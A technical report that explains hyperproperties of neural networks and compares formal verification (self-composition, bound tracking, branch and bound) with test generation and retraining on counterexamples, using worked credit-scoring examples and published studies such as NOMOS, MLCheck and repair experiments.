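# Formal verification versus data augmentation for hyperproperties of neural networks

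## Properties that compare several runs of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function, with parameters learned from example data, that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. Each evaluation of the network on one input is called a run. A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates two or more runs of the same network. For example, a hyperproperty can require that a higher income never lowers the credit score, or that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision.

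Developers pursue such requirements in two broad ways. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that a trained network meets the requirement on every input in a stated set. In data augmentation, they add examples of the desired behaviour to the training data so that the network learns it, and then usually measure the effect with tests. Many projects use both, and it then takes some care to tell which method supports which claim.

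### Why one applicant cannot reveal a violation

Suppose a bank's network must not lower an applicant's score when only the income rises. The network gives an applicant with an income of 40,000 a score of 0.62, and an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 41,000 a score of 0.60. Together the two runs break the rule, but this can't be detected from either run alone. According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, regulation imposes rules like this in credit scoring, insurance pricing and some clinical decisions.

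An ordinary property concerns one run at a time. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a property as a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs; a network has the property if every input in the first set produces an output in the second. "Every score lies between 0 and 1" is such a property, and a single applicant with a score of 1.3 is a counterexample. For a hyperproperty, they replace the single input with a list of inputs, and whether the outputs are acceptable may depend on all the inputs and outputs together. A counterexample is then also a list, which for the income rule is a pair of applicants.

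The term "hyperproperty" comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) modelled a system as a set of traces, each the record of one execution. They wanted to state policies such as noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. Examining a single trace cannot show whether a system obeys this policy, because whether that trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Hyperproperties are simpler to state for neural networks. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) observe that the input to a deterministic network determines its whole run, so "for all runs" can be replaced by "for all inputs".

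Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k runs. The income rule is a 2-safety property, and 1-safety is ordinary safety. Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them over all its runs. For some hyperproperties, no fixed k is enough. One example is "the mean response time over all runs stays below one second", because fast responses in other runs might offset any finite set of slow ones. A limit on the gap between two groups' average approval rates is similar.

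Local robustness, the property that verification researchers have studied most, requires that small changes to one given input do not change the network's decision. It falls just outside the class of hyperproperties because, as Boetius and Leue explain, a single run can refute it. The decision on the given input serves as a reference, and one run on a nearby input shows whether the decision has changed. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, writes the same requirement over pairs of runs, but one run in each pair always starts from the given input. Global robustness extends the requirement to every input in a stated domain, so there is no fixed reference input and only a pair of runs can show a failure.

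The word "hyperproperty" has a second meaning in this field. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "hyper-properties" for guarantees that hold for any input, rather than only for inputs close to the data. Global robustness fits both definitions. A single run can refute "Every possible applicant scores between 0 and 1", so that is a hyperproperty only in the 2025 paper's sense. The income rule, if restricted to applicants who closely resemble one real customer, fits only Clarkson and Schneider's definition. From here on, "hyperproperty" has Clarkson and Schneider's meaning, which depends on the number of runs rather than the size of the input set.

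### Three hyperproperties in symbols

Here, f(x) is a network's output on input x, x′ is a second input, and X is the set of inputs that the requirement covers.

- Monotonicity in input i: for all x, x′ in X, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and x and x′ agree on every other input, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- Global robustness: for all x, x′ in X, if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
- Individual fairness: for all x, x′ in X, if x and x′ agree on every unprotected attribute, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

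Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate, ε is the size of the input change, and δ is the output change that the requirement tolerates. The robustness line follows *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where X is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every input. The fairness line is the strictest reading of "similar people". Athavale and colleagues also let the unprotected attributes differ slightly, and Wurm mentions a graded version, due to Dwork and colleagues, in which two people's outcomes may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

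A specification states such a requirement exactly, including X, and small mistakes in it matter. For example, Boetius and Leue's printed formula for monotonicity constrains only the chosen input, omitting the condition that the two cases "agree on every other input". Read literally, it would compare a high-income applicant deep in debt with a lower-income applicant who owes nothing, and only a network that ignored everything except income could satisfy it.

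Boetius and Leue point out that only a useless network can satisfy a robustness specification that requires nearby inputs to receive the same class instead of similar scores. A chain of steps shorter than ε links any two inputs in the box, and every step must preserve the class, so the whole box must receive a single class. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the condition only where the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs being compared.

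### What each method takes in and gives out

| Activity | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A trained network and a specification | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer |
| Certification | A network, a specification and stated assumptions | A guarantee that holds under those assumptions |
| Test generation | A network, a property and a way of choosing inputs | Inputs to run, and any violations among them |
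| Data augmentation | Training data and a way of transforming or generating examples | A larger training set and, after retraining, a different network |

A verification program, or verifier, usually searches for a violation of the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data*, describe the possible answers. "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable, means that no violation exists and the property holds. "SAT" means that a violation exists, and it comes with a counterexample. A tool that uses approximations may also return "unknown". To check a hyperproperty, verifiers usually join copies of the network into one larger network, so that a pair of runs becomes a single run.

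A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a property that the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they may report a pair of inputs that doesn't violate the property. Fukuda and colleagues' remedy is to run the network on both inputs and check whether the outputs violate it.

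Verification is one way to certify that a network has a property. An engineer can also choose an architecture that guarantees the property, such as one that is monotone for all parameter values. Another option is to run random tests and compute a statistical certificate, which is an upper bound, valid with a stated confidence, on how often the property fails under a stated input distribution. This report calls an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft system "regulatory certification" to distinguish it from these methods.

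Test generation automatically searches for inputs that reveal violations, either at random or with guidance. Data augmentation changes the training set instead. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) lists the choices an engineer has to make when the aim is robustness: how far to perturb the training inputs, how to measure that distance, and how to sample the perturbed versions. Adversarial training is closely related. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as finding the perturbation within the allowed distance that most degrades the network's performance, and training on the perturbed input.

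There are good reasons to want both verification and data augmentation. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that are not in the data set. Verification does not repair a network, and Flinkow and colleagues note that it is effective only if the trained network already has the property, which standard training often fails to ensure.

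### Refuting and proving

All three formulas begin with "for all", so one counterexample refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by running the network twice. Passing tests usually doesn't prove the claim. If income can take any value in a range, for example, there are infinitely many pairs of applicants, and any finite number of tests leaves almost all of them untried. When the domain is finite, testing every possible input can prove the claim. An application form with 20 yes-or-no fields has about a million possible inputs, and a program can run them all.

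Complexity theory shows a similar asymmetry. Wurm proves that deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the decision always stays the same when the protected attribute is swapped is also co-NP-complete. Membership in co-NP means that every violation has a short witness, here the offending pair of inputs, which a computer can check quickly. Completeness means that no algorithm is fast on every such network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that checking a counterexample requires only running the network, whereas checking a claim of safety requires a proof certificate and a separate program to verify it.

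Casadio and colleagues encountered the gap between passed tests and proofs when they examined the local robustness of small two-layer networks they had trained on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs. Local robustness is an ordinary property, but the difficulty with sampling is the same. When they perturbed images at random, 100% of the samples met one definition of robustness and more than 98% met another, results they called deceivingly high. For an accurate network with ordinary training, the verifier Marabou proved robustness for between 0 and 1.5% of the images, depending on the definition and the data set. The comparison is rough because they give few details of the sampling experiment. Both results can still be right, because the first counts perturbations while the second counts images, and a single bad perturbation is enough to disqualify an image.

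In the same experiments, networks trained on randomly perturbed images withstood attacks less well than networks trained without augmentation. This surprised the researchers, who add that augmentation tends to need larger networks. A training penalty on steep changes in the output did far better. With it, the share of clothing images for which one standard form of robustness held rose from 0.5% to 100%, and the share of traffic signs from 0 to 97%. Marabou verified that robustness held for these images under every perturbation in the allowed range.

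### A network with a small dip

A network small enough to work through by hand shows all of this at once. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), let

f(x) = x − 3 ReLU(x − 0.50) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.51), for x between 0 and 1.

Here x is income on a scale from 0 to 1 and f(x) is the credit score. Up to x = 0.50, both ReLU terms are zero and f(x) = x. Between 0.50 and 0.51, the first term is active, the slope is 1 − 3 = −2, and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Above 0.51, the two terms together subtract a constant, so f(x) = x − 0.03 and the score rises again. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and no single run looks wrong. But if the bank lends at scores of 0.49 and above, an applicant with income 0.50 gets the loan and one with income 0.51 does not.

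Suppose a tester draws two incomes uniformly at random, calls the smaller one a and the larger one b, and checks that f(a) ≤ f(b). The test fails only if b lies in or just beyond the dip, where the score is below f(a). The interval of failing values of b grows linearly in length from 0 to 0.03 as a goes from 0.48 to 0.50, then shrinks linearly back to 0 as a reaches 0.51. The failing pairs (a, b) therefore form a region of area ½ × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00045. Either draw can be the smaller one, which doubles the probability of failure to 0.0009. The probability that 1,000 independent pairs all pass is then 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 41%.

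Ten thousand random pairs would almost certainly catch this dip but would probably miss a narrower one. Replacing 0.51 with 0.501 shrinks the dip to a tenth of its width and cuts the failure probability by a factor of 100, so ten thousand pairs would all pass about 91% of the time. For any number of random pairs, some dip is narrow enough that they would probably miss it. A regular grid can miss a dip too. The 21 incomes 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 form 210 pairs, all of which pass because the two incomes in a failing pair are always less than 0.03 apart. Passing random tests supports a bound on how often pairs fail, but it doesn't prove that no pair fails.

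A complete verifier would search for a ≤ b in [0, 1] with f(a) > f(b), and would return SAT with a pair such as (0.50, 0.51). It could also return (0.49, 0.515), where the scores are 0.49 and 0.485. The score is rising at both of these incomes, so separate proofs that f is monotone on [0, 0.50] and on [0.51, 1] would not prove that it is monotone on their union.

The same verifier would return UNSAT for a different hyperproperty, global robustness with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02. The slope of f is always between −2 and 2, so any two incomes at most 0.01 apart have scores at most 0.02 apart. This single argument proves the property for infinitely many pairs of incomes.

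Now let the developer add the failing pair (0.50, 0.51) to the training data. The labels already pose a problem, since the counterexample shows that the two scores are in the wrong order without showing which of them is at fault. Say the developer settles on a score of 0.50 for the lower income and 0.51 for the higher, and retrains. The dip may disappear. But the result may also be

g(x) = x − 3 ReLU(x − 0.51) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.52),

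which matches both new labels exactly and falls from 0.51 to 0.49 between x = 0.51 and x = 0.52. The old pair now passes. The failure probability is still 0.0009, and 1,000 fresh random pairs still have a 41% chance of turning up nothing.

Running the retrained network g on the old pair shows only that this pair no longer fails. The robustness proof applies only to f, so although g has the same property, someone has to prove it again. To learn whether g is monotone on the whole of [0, 1], the developer has to run the verifier again on g's parameters, and it would return another counterexample.

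## Generating tests and retraining on the failures

A developer who has no proof of a hyperproperty can still search for inputs that violate it and add them to the training data. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a language for writing k-safety properties, and a program that turns each property into an automatic tester. In one experiment, the researchers fed the violations back into training.

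### From a written rule to a test loop

One example uses COMPAS, a data set for predicting how likely people with criminal records are to reoffend. A small neural network trained on this data rates each person's risk as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). Its ratings must be monotonic in the number of felonies, so a person with more felonies and an otherwise identical record must not receive a lower rating.

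A NOMOS specification contains a precondition on the inputs, some Python code that runs the network, and a postcondition on the outputs. In words, the felony rule looks like this:

1. Take a person's record, x1.
2. Copy it and add between 1 and 10 felonies, chosen at random, to get x2.
3. Precondition: x2 has no more than 20 felonies.
4. Run the network on x1 and x2 to get the risks d1 and d2.
5. Postcondition: d1 ≤ d2.

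NOMOS translates the specification into a Python program. Without its bookkeeping, the program amounts to this loop:

```
tests_left = 5000
while tests_left > 0:
    x1 = random record from the test set
    x2 = copy of x1 with 1 to 10 more felonies
    if x2 has more than 20 felonies:
        go back and draw again
    d1 = network(x1)
    d2 = network(x2)
    if d1 > d2:
        save the pair (x1, x2)
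    tests_left = tests_left - 1
```

The test set is the data that the developers kept out of training. A draw that fails the precondition doesn't count toward the 5,000 tests. Each saved pair is a counterexample, and the program discards duplicates before counting the pairs.

### Why the tester needs no correct answers

This is called metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Christakis and colleagues give the example of loosening a database query's conditions. If the query then returns fewer results, the tester knows the database has a bug, even without knowing the correct number of results.

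The same reasoning applies to the felony rule. No one knows the true risk for an invented person with five extra felonies, so there is no label to compare with the network's output. But the order of the two outputs is enough to show a violation. Even a perfectly accurate network could violate the rule, because accuracy is measured on real records and the rule also covers invented ones.

Some NOMOS properties use labels. For example, one requires that a network recognise a sharp picture of a handwritten digit if it recognises a blurred version, so the tester has to know which digit the picture shows.

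In games and control tasks, metamorphic testing can also identify avoidable failures. A crash alone doesn't prove that a controller is at fault, because in some situations every controller would crash. But if the controller crashes more often in some traffic than in the same traffic with an extra car, at least some of the crashes were avoidable. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, tested this in a driving simulation simple enough to compute the best possible play. These comparisons found 632 avoidable failures on average, against 650 for a method that knew the best play.

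### Thirty properties and 24 violations

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models trained on six data sets: criminal records, credit applications, digit images, spoken commands, hotel reviews and a lunar landing game. They ran 5,000 tests per property with each of 10 random seeds and found violations of 24 properties. For the criminal records and the credit applications, they tested a decision tree as well as a neural network. Neural networks violated 21 of the 24 properties, and only decision trees violated the other three. Except for the landing game, 5,000 tests of a neural network took 5 to 20 minutes.

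For the rule that more misdemeanours must not lower the risk, the tester found an average of 620 distinct counterexamples per run. For the same rule about prior offences, it found an average of 0.5, or five across all ten runs. In at least five of those runs, the network must therefore have passed all 5,000 tests even though it violates the property.

Six properties had no violations on any model. Four of them held trivially, because the feature almost never affected the output. Two of these concern whether a person is a recidivist, and the other two concern the size of a borrower's instalments relative to income. If a feature doesn't affect the output, changing it can't move the output in the wrong direction. So a passed test, or even a proof of the property, doesn't show that the network uses the feature sensibly. A tester can detect this by also counting how often changing the feature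 changes the output.

The detailed results of Christakis and colleagues contradict their suggestion that the training data was enough to make the remaining two properties hold. One property is that fewer felonies must not raise the risk. The reverse rule, that more felonies must not lower the risk, had an average of 43 counterexamples per run on the neural network. As worded, the two rules are the same hyperproperty, so swapping the two records in any of those counterexamples produces a counterexample to the "fewer felonies" rule. The other property, about removing a violent recidivist's flag, also has a reverse that both models violated.

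The tester missed these failures because it always starts with a real record and generates the second one. In a counterexample to the "more felonies" rule, the person with more felonies is the generated one, and the test set probably contains few real people like that whose felonies the tester could remove. "Never violated" here means that the tester found no violation near the test records. The COMPAS network has only 30 hidden units, so a complete verifier could probably have proved or disproved all 12 of its properties.

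### Letting a solver choose the tests

A year before NOMOS, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used a more directed search. MLCheck treats the tested model as a black box that it can only query. It collects the model's predictions on random inputs and trains a second, simpler model to imitate them. This surrogate is a decision tree or a small neural network, and a solver can analyse it because its internal structure is known.

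Suppose the rule is that changing a sensitive feature b must not change the decision when the other features, a, c and d, stay the same. MLCheck makes two copies of the surrogate, numbered 1 and 2, and asks the solver for values that satisfy

a₁ = a₂, b₁ ≠ b₂, c₁ = c₂, d₁ = d₂ and class₁ ≠ class₂.

Any solution is a pair that violates the rule on the surrogate. MLCheck then runs the tested model on the same pair. If the tested model violates the rule too, MLCheck adds the pair to the test suite. If the surrogate's predictions were wrong, MLCheck adds the inputs and the tested model's outputs to the surrogate's training data and retrains the surrogate. The tested model never changes, whereas the counterexample-guided training covered under monotonicity adds the solver's counterexamples to the training data of the network that has to satisfy the property.

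Every pair in the test suite is a real counterexample. But if the solver finds no solution, it has proved the rule only for the surrogate.

The directed search was most useful when violations were rare. Sharma and colleagues trained digit classifiers on data that included 10,000 poisoned images, then tested whether every image with a certain pattern in the corner received a class chosen by an attacker. This is an ordinary property, not a hyperproperty, and training had made violations hard to find. A random tester designed to spread out its inputs found none for any of the 16 combinations of network, pattern and class, in 20 attempts at each. MLCheck found a violation every time with a neural network as its surrogate but none with a decision tree, so the solver helped only when the surrogate imitated the classifier well enough.

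Their fairness tests, which do concern a hyperproperty, depended on the surrogate in the same way. In one classifier, trained on credit data with a method meant to make it fair, the decision-tree version of MLCheck found an average of 121 unfair pairs and the neural version found none. In a classifier trained with a different fairness method, the tree version found none and the neural version found about 20. A developer using only one version would have wrongly judged one of these classifiers fair.

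MLCheck outperformed two specialised fairness testers in most comparisons. Sharma and colleagues don't expect it to work for classifiers of images with thousands of pixels, because that many features would be hard for the solver to handle.

### Retraining a lunar lander

Christakis and colleagues counted the violations and also tried to use them in training. They chose LunarLander, a game in which a simulated craft must land on its two legs on uneven ground. A neural network, called the policy, decides at each moment which engine to fire. The property requires that if the craft lands safely, it also lands safely when the ground is lower, which gives it more time to land. Engine thrust is partly random, so the tester plays ten games with the original ground and ten with the lower ground, using the same random seeds for both. The lower ground must produce at least as many safe landings. Christakis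 and colleagues count this as a 20-safety property. Enişer points out that it becomes a 2-safety property if one call returns the outcome of all ten games.

In the previous section, the developer had to invent correct scores for the failing pair of incomes before retraining. A policy trained by trial and error doesn't need correct answers supplied, because the game rewards or penalises whatever the policy does, so the developer only has to add the starting position to the training.

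Normal training starts each game from a random position. Guided training, as Christakis and colleagues call it, starts some games instead from positions where the tester has found a violation. Training pauses at regular intervals while the tester searches the current policy for new violations. The share of games that start from failing positions grows as training goes on. Recent failures get priority, but older ones stay in the pool so that the policy doesn't forget them.

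They ran each kind of training 10 times and saved policies along the way. From each run, they picked the policy with the fewest detected violations and the policy with the highest reward. The averages below come from their published results for individual runs.

| Policy picked from each run | Training | Mean violations | Range | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | Normal | 16.7 | 8 to 28 | 176.6 |
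| Fewest violations | Guided | 10.9 | 2 to 19 | 192.7 |
| Highest reward | Normal | 22.7 | 11 to 32 | 206.7 |
| Highest reward | Guided | 18.4 | 7 to 34 | 229.1 |

Among the policies with the fewest violations, guided training did better in eight of ten comparisons and tied in the other two, but no run reached zero violations. The results were more mixed for the highest-reward policies, which a developer would normally keep. Guided training had fewer violations in seven of those comparisons and more in three, although its reward was higher in nine.

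This is decent evidence that training on failing positions reduces the number of failures this tester detects, without obviously reducing reward. It doesn't show that any of the policies has the property, since all of them still had known counterexamples. The lowest counts also make both kinds of training look somewhat better than they are, because Christakis and colleagues picked those policies using the same counts they then compared. Reusing tests this way weakens the statistical evidence they provide, as a later section explains.

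Enişer repeated the study with six random seeds, two more tasks and a stricter comparison, in which each guided policy had to match the best reward from normal training before its violations counted. In the driving simulation, guided training still produced fewer violations. In LunarLander, the benefit appeared only when Enişer accepted policies with up to 3% less reward, and for a simulated two-legged walker there was no benefit. These results may still overstate the benefit of guided training, because the comparison leaves out guided runs that never reached the required reward. Enişer concludes that no single setting of the method works well on every task.

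### Invalid tests and failures that training did not cause

Recent work has extended metamorphic testing well beyond small classifiers. Enişer used 38 properties to test four language models that translate code between programming languages, and found thousands of violations. One property is that renaming a parameter in a Java program must not change the values returned by its Python translation. Retraining a large model on such failures can be expensive, so Enişer also built a search that doesn't change the model. It generates new translations with slightly different settings until one satisfies all the properties or the search budget runs out.

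A violation is informative only if the changed input should have the predicted effect. In NOMOS, the person who writes the specification has to get this right. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) checks it for every test of neural networks that predict solutions to optimisation problems, such as the cheapest way to run a power grid or the shortest route through a set of cities. A pair of problems counts as a test only after a conventional solver has solved both and confirmed that the solutions correspond.

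Adding a city at the midpoint of a road on the shortest route shouldn't change the route, but their solver rounds distances to whole numbers, which can break this relationship. For problems with 100 cities, the check led them to reject 42% of these tests.

Nair and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the prediction error that a violation implies. An optimisation problem can have several equally good solutions, so two different predictions might both be right. Suppose the predictions differ by δ, and any two correct solutions differ by at most D. If both predictions were within a distance e of a correct solution, δ could be at most D + 2e. At least one prediction must therefore be wrong by (δ − D)/2 or more. The bound doesn't identify which one, so the labelling problem remains.

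The most thoroughly tested of their models was GridSFM, which predicts generator settings for power grids. Renumbering a grid's connection points changes nothing physical, so it should only renumber the predictions. On a standard grid with 14 connection points, renumbering changed one prediction by about 30,000 times the threshold for rounding error. GridSFM failed each of the 13 tested relations on at least one of five grids. Copies with random, untrained weights failed nearly the same relations.

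That last result suggests that many of the failures come from how the model reads its input, which would make retraining a poor remedy. So Nair and colleagues repaired GridSFM without changing its weights. They corrected the code that computes some of its input features and sorted the tables that describe the grid into a fixed order. Two versions of a table that differ only in row order then become identical inputs, and the model must give identical outputs. Sorting therefore guarantees that row order doesn't affect the output, and the tests only confirm that the code works.

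### Whether repairs cause new failures

The repaired GridSFM still failed 10 of the 13 relations, including one that reverses the stored direction of a power line. When Nair and colleagues checked whether the repair had harmed the predictions, they could show on only one of four grids that accuracy had worsened by no more than 10%, and on only two that violations of the grid's physical constraints had stayed within the same margin. These results don't prove that the repair did harm, but they don't rule it out. When the researchers ran more tests on another grid model, GENCO, two of eight clean results turned into failures.

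Most of the other recent evidence on repairs concerns ordinary properties. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to fix an image classifier for cars at Fujitsu. Their tool adjusts a small number of weights to correct known errors without causing new ones. The more heavily they penalised new errors, the fewer old errors the tool fixed. When they required no new errors in either the training or the test data, it typically fixed one image or none.

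Results were better for the small networks in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). A language model edited the weights directly and removed all 16 flaws it had detected. A search through about 20 million further inputs per repair found no broken decisions for 12 of the repairs and one each for two others. A scripted method that was given the broken rule also fixed every network, but in 6 of 18 networks it made correct decisions wrong, for as many as 5,074 inputs.

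*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) checks networks on every possible input for one task, which was feasible because the set of inputs was small. The networks read a sequence of up to seven values, drawn from six symbols, and report how often each value occurs. One network was right on every sampled test, but a solver found that it answered six when given seven copies of the number 4, because no training example had required the answer seven. The researchers then ran a similar network on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, all on sequences in which some value occurred six or seven times. They added examples of this kind to the training data and trained five new networks, none of which made an error on any input.

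The same approach did worse on a sorting task. In one experiment, retraining fixed the targeted inputs but increased the total number of failures. With the training recipe Lee and colleagues finally chose, only one of five sorting networks passed the exhaustive check. The added examples made a correct network more likely, but finding out which networks were correct required checking every input.

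## Proving a property with two copies of the network

If a network has only a few hundred thousand possible inputs, a program can run it on every one. A network that takes a real-valued income has infinitely many, so a verifier must reason about whole sets of inputs at once, and for a hyperproperty, about sets of input pairs. SABRE, a verifier for global robustness that Fukuda and colleagues published in 2026, joins two copies of the network and computes how far apart their values can be. If the answer is too imprecise, it splits the problem into cases.

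### Turning a pair of runs into one run

Many verifiers can answer questions of one standard form: does the network's output stay at or above 0 for every input in a box? Self-composition puts a hyperproperty into this form. Boetius and Leue build the larger network from these parts:

1. A generator takes a point from a box and turns it into a pair of inputs that the specification covers.
2. Two copies of the tested network, with identical parameters, process one input each.
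3. A checker takes both inputs and both outputs and computes a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the property.

The generator and the checker are also small neural networks, but instead of training them, an engineer sets their parameters by hand to express the specification exactly. Boetius and Leue prove that the larger network's output is at least 0 on the whole box if and only if the original network has the hyperproperty. If a verifier finds a point where the output is negative, the generator maps that point to a pair of inputs that violates the hyperproperty.

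For monotonicity in income, the box supplies two incomes u and v in either order, and the generator sorts them. It needs only ReLU units to do so:

max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v) and min(u, v) = v − ReLU(v − u).

The lower income goes to the first copy and the higher one to the second, and the checker subtracts the first score from the second. Both copies must also receive the same values for all other inputs, so the box should supply those once and the generator should send them to both. Boetius and Leue's printed generator and formula both omit this condition.

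The credit-scoring function f from the first section has only one input, so its larger network is

F(u, v) = f(max(u, v)) − f(min(u, v)), for u and v between 0 and 1.

At u = 0.51 and v = 0.50, the generator swaps the incomes, the copies return 0.50 and 0.48, and F is −0.02. F has six ReLU units, two that sort the incomes and two in each copy of f.

Other properties need a different generator and checker. For global robustness, the generator takes an input and an offset of at most ε in each coordinate, adds them, and clips the result to the domain X. The checker computes δ minus the size of the difference between the outputs. For individual fairness, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network for each value of the protected attribute.

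Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but the method has since become easier to use. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the competition's old specification language could not express properties that apply the same network several times. The new language can declare several networks in one specification, which should reduce the need for hand-built generators.

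Self-composition changes the form of the question but doesn't make it easier to answer. Boetius and Leue say that specialised techniques are still needed, and the reason is how verifiers compute bounds.

### Why separate bounds are too loose

Most fast verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. The simplest kind tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Recall that f(x) = x − 3 ReLU(x − 0.50) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.51). For incomes between 0 and 1, the limits are:

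- x lies between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(x − 0.50) lies between 0 and 0.50.
- ReLU(x − 0.51) lies between 0 and 0.49.
- f(x) therefore lies between 0 − 1.50 + 0 = −1.50 and 1 − 0 + 1.47 = 2.47.

The true scores run from 0 to 0.97. The computed range contains all of them, so it is sound, but it is loose because the interval method combines values that never occur together. A score of −1.50 would require both an income of 0 and a first ReLU term of 0.50, which only an income of 1 produces. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method returns −1 to 1 because it does not track that one value is the negative of the other.

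Suppose two incomes differ by at most 0.1, and we want to know how far apart their scores can be. If a verifier bounds each copy of f separately, the bounds allow one score to be 2.47 and the other −1.50, a difference of 3.97. This figure doesn't depend on how close the incomes are, and would be the same if they were identical. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), a paper on comparing two networks, describes an extreme case of this weakness, in which separate intervals cannot prove that two identical networks agree on the same input. Tighter bounds on each copy would not solve the problem, because even the exact range of scores, from 0 to 0.97, gives a difference of 0.97.

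A verifier can instead track the difference between the copies from the first layer onward. The incomes differ by at most 0.1. Subtracting 0.50 from both leaves their difference unchanged, so the inputs to each ReLU unit also differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each of the two ReLU terms differs by at most 0.1 between the copies. The scores therefore differ by at most

0.1 + 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

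The true maximum is 0.1, which occurs when the incomes are 0 and 0.1. Difference tracking still overestimates it, but by far less than the separate bounds do. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to *ReluDiff*, explains that the separate bounds are looser because they are subtracted only at the end, after both have accumulated errors, whereas difference tracking starts before the errors build up.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, found the same pattern in a network with two inputs and two hidden units. For inputs at most 0.1 apart, the outputs could differ by at most 0.2. They obtained a bound of 1.5 by analysing the copies separately, layer by layer, and a bound of 0.3 by linking each hidden unit to its twin in the other copy.

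### A false alarm and how to remove it

Suppose the specification allows scores to differ by at most δ = 0.2 when incomes differ by at most 0.1. The function f satisfies it, but a verifier whose best bound is 0.7 cannot prove this. It may report a pair of incomes such as 0.45 and 0.55 as a possible violation. Running f on them gives scores of 0.45 and 0.52, which differ by only 0.07, so the pair satisfies the specification and adding it to the training data would not correct a real failure.

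Branch and bound deals with false alarms by splitting the problem into smaller cases, computing new bounds for each, and splitting again where the bounds are still too loose. The bound of 0.7 comes from assuming that as income rises by 0.1, the first ReLU term falls by 0.1 while the second rises by 0.1. That cannot happen, because neither term falls when income rises. The verifier can use this fact once the order of the two incomes is fixed, so it splits the problem into two cases, one for each order.

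If a is the lower income and b the higher one, their difference d lies between 0 and 0.1. Both ReLU terms then rise by between 0 and 0.1, so f(b) − f(a) lies between −0.3 and 0.4. The opposite order is symmetric and gives the same limits. One split reduces the bound from 0.7 to 0.4, which is still above 0.2.

The remaining error comes from treating the two ReLU terms as independent. A second split, at the income of 0.50 where the first term becomes active, removes enough of it:

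- If both incomes are at most 0.50, both ReLU terms are 0 and the scores differ by d, which is at most 0.1.
- If both are at least 0.50, the first term rises by exactly d and the second by between 0 and d. The score changes by between −2d and d, so between −0.2 and 0.1.
- If a is below 0.50 and b above it, let s = b − 0.50, which is at most d. The first term rises by s and the second by between 0 and s. The score changes by between d − 3s and d, which again lies between −0.2 and 0.1.

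No case exceeds 0.2, so the property holds for all pairs of incomes. The bounds are loose, since the score never falls by more than 0.02, but they are tight enough to prove the property.

General-purpose verifiers do this on a much larger scale. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, computes a linear lower bound on the output over a box of inputs. If that bound is inconclusive, the program splits the box into smaller ones and bounds each of them. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the program, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. Verifiers can also split on a ReLU unit, treating negative and positive inputs to the unit as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

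### RaVeN's bounds and RABBit's splits

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, tracks differences through every layer, but with sloping limits instead of fixed ones. Let d be the difference between the two copies' inputs to one ReLU unit, and suppose that d lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, RaVeN places the difference between the unit's outputs between two straight lines:

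l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ output difference ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

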